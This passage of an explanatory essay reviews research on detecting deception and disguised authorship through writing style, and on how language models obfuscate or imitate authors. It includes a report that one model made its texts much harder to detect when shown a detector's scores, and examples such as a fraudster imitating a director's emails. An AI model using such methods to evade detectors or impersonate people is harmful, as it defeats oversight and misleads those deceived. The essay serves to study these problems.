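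The studies they review suggest that the effects differ. Fake positive hotel reviews contained more positive words than real ones, and fake negative reviews contained more negative words, so the effect depended on what the writer wanted readers to believe. In conference calls about company finances, deceptive finance chiefs used more words expressing certainty, while deceptive chief executives used more words expressing hesitation. A classifier that learned any of these patterns could do well on similar texts but fail on a different collection. A study of trolls on a news site found that non-linguistic information worked better than any linguistic feature of the comments.

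Gröndahl and Asokan extend the conclusion to disguised style, where they think a general sign of obfuscation is unlikely. They do not discuss the 2012 detector, which is the most direct evidence against their view, although the detector's problems with subject matter would have helped their case. They cite the 2012 paper for its features and for the hoax. They say it demonstrated "a close linguistic correlation" between the blog and MacMaster's other writing, but a test with three candidates cannot establish that much. They also say that only two of the studies they reviewed had tested whether obfuscation is detectable, and both concerned software.

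Later research on lying has mostly supported them. In *UNIDECOR*, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) combined English datasets, including online reviews, court testimony, opinions and dialogue from strategy games. They had difficulty getting a model trained on one kind of text to work on another.

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) went further and removed some of the clues that come from how researchers collect data. They asked people to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true. Because arguing for something can change a person's mind, in later versions of the experiment they asked about belief both before and after writing.

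Honest and deceptive participants thus had the same task, unlike those in the 2012 experiment. The usual signs of lying were almost unrelated to deception in both German and English. Several kinds of classifier, including large language models, performed close to chance, although some had done well on older datasets. Velutharambath and colleagues concluded that earlier successes probably came largely from quirks in the data.

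Afroz and colleagues could best reply that hiding one's style is different from lying. A liar can change a single fact and leave the rest of the text as it was, but someone hiding their style has to change the features that stylometry measures, so it is more plausible that they leave a trace. Juola's success with unfamiliar writers is some evidence for this, although subject matter could also explain it. Gröndahl and Asokan also accept that linguistic features can help within a single domain, especially alongside metadata, so a detector built for one particular forum might still work.

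Disguise is a change from a writer's own habits, so one person's disguise may look like another person's normal prose. Without samples of the writer's usual style, a detector needs disguised texts to resemble each other and to differ from what other people write naturally. Amina's group posts had shorter sentences and fewer adjectives than MacMaster's own. In the laboratory, imitations of McCarthy differed from regular writing in the same ways. But the detector had nothing MacMaster had written as himself to compare with Amina's posts, and it labelled them all regular.

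## What does this suggest for spotting deception written with a machine's help?

Software could make disguised texts resemble each other more, because one program may rewrite thousands of people's prose in much the same way. But the reason given in 2012 for expecting traces was the mental effort of hiding one's style, and that doesn't apply to a language model, a program that produces text by predicting likely words. The Undeutsch hypothesis, that accounts of real experiences differ from invented ones, doesn't help either, because a model has no experiences to draw on, whether the story is true or false. Any trace must come from patterns in the program's writing. Afroz and colleagues limited their conclusion to "manual countermeasures".

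Software can disguise a text that a person wrote, imitate a named person, or write as somebody who doesn't exist. A whistleblower might have a letter paraphrased, a fraudster might request emails in a company director's style, and a hoaxer like MacMaster might now have a model write all of a blog like Amina's. Some of the whistleblower's style may survive the paraphrasing because the software works from their own sentences, but a blog written entirely by a model may contain none of the hoaxer's style.

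### Translation and Anonymouth

In 2012, an easy way to disguise a text with software was to translate it into another language and back. Caliskan and Greenstadt tried this in *Translate once, translate twice, translate thrice and attribute* (2012), using Google's and Bing's translators on 126 passages by thirteen authors. They trained one classifier on the original English passages and used it to attribute the translated versions. They used another to identify which company's software had produced each translation.

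| Languages between the two English versions | Right author, Google | Right author, Bing | Right translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 97.6% | 96.8% | 90.9% |
| Japanese | 89.7% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Japanese, then German | 87.3% | 77.8% | 98.8% |

Across all the translations, the first classifier identified the right author 91.5% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the untranslated passages and 7.7% for guessing. The second identified the right translator 91.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Function words, which dominated the 2012 detector's ranking, revealed more about the translator than about the author.

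The 91.5% figure is probably too high. The classifier seems to have been trained on the English original of every passage it later had to attribute, so shared vocabulary could have revealed the author. Wang and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, concluded that round-trip translation does alter a writer's style to some extent. The translator test also included no untranslated texts, so it shows that Google's translations can be told apart from Bing's, but not that anyone could tell a translated text from an ordinary one.

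Anonymouth, the Drexel laboratory's tool, left the rewriting to the user. It flagged recurring words, repeated punctuation and sentence rhythm, according to The New Republic. When the magazine asked the team to anonymise some famous passages, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* became "It was both a great time, and a poor time". In McDonald, Afroz and colleagues' *Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"* (2012), 80% of participants anonymised their documents against a limited set of features, but the disguise failed against larger sets. Participants also found it hard to change something they had already written.

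Afroz and colleagues warned that a tool of this kind might let writers hide the features that indicate deception, especially the twenty most informative. They thought it equally possible that the changes would themselves look like disguise, particularly in imitations. Juola worried about the second outcome. If Anonymouth left "toolmarks", an investigator could learn that the program had altered a message and narrow the list of suspects to people who had it on their computers.

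### Detecting automatic disguise

Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, tested whether three programs that automatically rewrite text leave such marks. The first simplified documents by rule, for example by removing parentheses and swapping in synonyms. The second pushed measurements such as sentence length towards the average for a collection of texts. The third, Mutant-X, searched for the word replacements that would make it hardest for an attribution program to identify the author.

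Mahmood and colleagues' detector looked for awkward word choices. English speakers say "strong tea", and a program that replaces "strong" with a synonym may produce "powerful tea", which is understandable but unlikely. The researchers used two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, to estimate how likely each word was in its context. They summarised the estimates for the whole document and trained a classifier on the summaries. Rewritten documents contained more unlikely words.

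The design avoided two weaknesses of the 2012 experiment. The disguised texts were altered versions of ordinary documents, so a detector could not recognize them by a special writing assignment, and no author appeared in both the training and test sets. The team also retrained the 2012 Writeprints detector and Juola's three-character method on the same texts. The table gives the F-measure for disguised texts. "Successful" disguises are those that fooled an attribution program.

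| Texts | Best new detector | Writeprints | Juola's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, all disguises | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Academic, successful disguises | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Blogs, all disguises | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Blogs, successful disguises | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The new detectors averaged 0.87. About 15% of the academic test texts were disguised, so a program that flagged every text would have scored 0.26, slightly better than Juola's method. Writeprints scored higher but still missed 62% of the disguised academic texts. Features that had detected people's disguises in the laboratory were poor at detecting a machine's, even after retraining.

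Mahmood and colleagues picked the best of 160 detector designs after seeing the scores, which somewhat inflates the result, although half of the designs averaged above 0.72. A bigger limitation is that success depended on the tool. On the academic texts, the detectors misclassified an average of 7% of the simplified documents but 72% of those from Mutant-X. The method also relies on clumsy rewriting, which leaves too many unlikely words. Current language models write fluently, so their paraphrases would probably contain too few.

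### How well do language models hide an author?

Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 paraphrase texts by 25 people who wrote film reviews, business reviews or blogs. For each person, they had trained classifiers called verifiers to decide whether that person wrote a text. The average F-measure of the verifiers built on BERT fell from 0.94 on the original texts to 0.63 after GPT-4's paraphrasing and 0.50 after Llama's. For verifiers using Writeprints features, it fell from 0.90 to 0.54 and 0.41 respectively.

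Results for individual people varied widely around the averages. After GPT-4's paraphrasing, the BERT verifier's score for one film reviewer fell from 0.99 to 0.01, while for another it stayed at 0.98. A whistleblower has no obvious way to know in advance which result they would get. Shokri and colleagues did not measure how much of the original meaning was preserved, so Llama may have hidden authors better partly by changing what they said.

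Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, compared GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-v3 at hiding and mimicking authors. They rated o3-mini best at hiding and GPT-4o-mini best at mimicking. But on their measure of shared vocabulary, each model's attempts to mimic authors scored only 0.01 higher than its attempts to hide the same authors. The ranking therefore means little, because either the models barely changed their behaviour when given opposite instructions or the measure was too crude to detect the change.

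### How well do they imitate one?

Two 2026 studies give a clearer picture of imitation. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts in which they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Participants wrote some texts without help and, for the others, edited a draft by OpenAI's o4-mini until it sounded like them. The researchers measured style with a program trained to place texts by the same author close together.

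Editing moved the drafts towards each participant's own style, but the edited drafts were still closer to machine writing than to the participant's unaided writing. They also resembled each other more than the unaided texts did. Yet participants felt that the edited drafts represented their style about as well as their unaided writing did.

Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write texts for the same tasks from scratch, after seeing one sample the participant had written unaided. They held back the participant's other unaided sample and measured how closely each version matched it. They also trained detectors to distinguish each kind of text from unaided human writing, and tested them on participants who were not in the training data.

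The detection scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-assisted text a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Text | Similarity to the person's own sample | Detection | Detection from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini draft | 0.498 | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| Draft edited by the person | 0.546 | 0.971 | 0.565 |
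| Claude Opus 4.7 imitation | 0.643 | 0.952 | 0.517 |
| GPT-5.5 imitation | 0.649 | 0.931 | 0.880 |

Two unaided texts by the same person had an average similarity of 0.701. The imitations therefore covered more than 70% of the distance between a generic draft and the person's own style, while the person's editing covered 24%. The comparison is a little unfair to the editors, who started from a draft made without any sample of their writing. Still, a model given one short sample came closer to someone's measured style than that person usually did by editing.

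The imitations were still detectable. Much of the signal for GPT-5.5 was the length of the texts, which a different assignment could remove. Length was almost useless for detecting Opus, so the detector must have found something in the writing itself. A detector trained on Opus also worked on GPT-5.5, with an AUC of 0.913, which suggests that the two models write alike in some ways. But in a small further experiment, Opus made its texts much harder to detect when it was given a fixed detector's scores. A published detector may therefore work best on people who don't try to evade it.

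The results make it more urgent to follow the Drexel team's suggestion that writing style shouldn't count as identifying evidence where deception is possible. Boing Boing (2011) reported after the team's 2011 talk that the researchers also doubted anyone could use stylometry to pin a text on an innocent person, but that doubt now looks misplaced.

### Could a model have kept "Amina" going?

When a model writes as an invented person from the start, its own habits should show most strongly, since nobody has asked it to copy a real writer. The unedited o4-mini drafts were almost perfectly detectable. Dentella and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT favors nouns over verbs. In another project, described by NJIT, researchers generated about 12,000 texts with six language models and distinguished them from human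 writing using a simple classifier and 66 linguistic features.

Those habits point to a model, though, not to the person using it. MacMaster may have struggled to maintain a second voice, but fatigue doesn't affect a model, and brief instructions don't reveal the user's habits to it. A model could also have done much of his work, including writing the 500 emails to Sandra Bagaria. The 2012 paper anticipated such help, suggesting that the laboratory's software might be useful to "authors who need to maintain a consistent narrative voice".

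The blogger dynomight argues that anyone who writes enough should in theory be linkable to their other writing, because each choice of words or punctuation may reveal another small preference. If a model writes for a persona, more text would mostly reveal more of the model's style, which also appears in what it writes for other users. More text might still help link several personas run by one person, if that person gave the model similar instructions or edited its output in the same way.

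A model could probably keep up Amina's prose style better than MacMaster did, but none of the evidence that exposed him depended on how well he wrote. It is less certain that a model could keep up the rest of her persona. The 2026 experiments used single texts of around 150 words, so they did not test whether a model could keep five years of relatives, addresses and opinions consistent.

### Machine use is not deceit

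Even a detector that recognised machine-written text perfectly would be poor at detecting deception where many honest people use the same software. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are deceptive, and a model wrote all 50. If a model also wrote 2% of the 950 honest posts, the detector would flag 69 posts, and 72% of those would be deceptive. If a model wrote 30% of the honest posts, the detector would flag 335, and only 15% would be deceptive.

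Baumler's participants were not trying to mislead anyone about who they were, and they believed the edited texts sounded like them. Yet Maier and colleagues detected their texts more easily than the imitations. Someone who used detection scores to look for impostors would have suspected these participants first.

False suspicion can do serious harm. Students have faced disciplinary action and other people have received death threats over suspected use of AI, according to WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, even though most people are bad at recognising machine-written text. Juola foresaw a similar problem in 2012 and compared disguised writing to encrypted email, which attracts suspicion because it is rare. Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, wanted everyone to encrypt their email so that nobody would stand out. Language models have made disguised writing less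 conspicuous in a similar way, since a whistleblower's paraphrased letter may now look like any other letter tidied up with software.

Signs of machine use are more informative when they contradict a specific claim. If a witness says they wrote a statement without help, evidence that a model wrote it bears directly on their honesty. The deception in that case is the claim about who wrote the statement, and the style is only a way to check it.

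### Looking for deception in content

In NYU Tandon's announcements, Greenstadt discusses using language models to find deceptive content. Others have inferred that the 2012 argument extends to text that models write. In her later work, she and her students have mostly examined the content of texts, which matters whether a person or a machine wrote them.

In 2024, Greenstadt and her doctoral student Julia Jose tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could find six propaganda techniques in news articles. The techniques included name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear and "flag-waving" (exploiting patriotic feeling). A smaller model built for the task beat all three on every technique. Greenstadt said that the language models did relatively well on name-calling and loaded language but worse on more complex techniques, and that "human discernment remains crucial". Those models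 are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

AdLens, a 2026 project by Greenstadt, Ritik Roongta and colleagues at NYU and Radboud University, applied language models to nearly 189,000 versions of software advertisements in Google's public archive. A lightweight search first picks out advertisements whose wording resembles known deceptive tactics, and a panel of openly available models then examines the text and images of those advertisements. The system is cheap to run, at $96 for a server and under $20 for graphics processor time, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google's transparency tool, even after they're reported*.

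The system identified 238 advertisements with fake warnings, such as a claim that 33 kinds of virus had damaged the reader's phone. It also found 3,346 with false or unrealistic promises and 258 that hid who was advertising or what they were selling. Together these make up about 2% of the collection and appeared on people's screens more than 100 million times. Some of the advertisements in the last group contained little more than a button labelled "Continue", which is too little text for a stylometric detector to measure.

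The approach is close to what Gröndahl and Asokan recommended, since it relies on similarity to known deceptive texts and on what the advertisements claim. It also suits advertising particularly well, because a reader can dismiss a promise to locate any phone from its number alone without knowing anything about the advertiser. But Amina's account of her life in Damascus was plausible and needed checking against outside records.

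Such records mattered for the advertisements too. The researchers traced one advertisement to a website used in a known malware campaign and reported it to Google, which took the advertisement down, but another 41 leading to the same website kept running.
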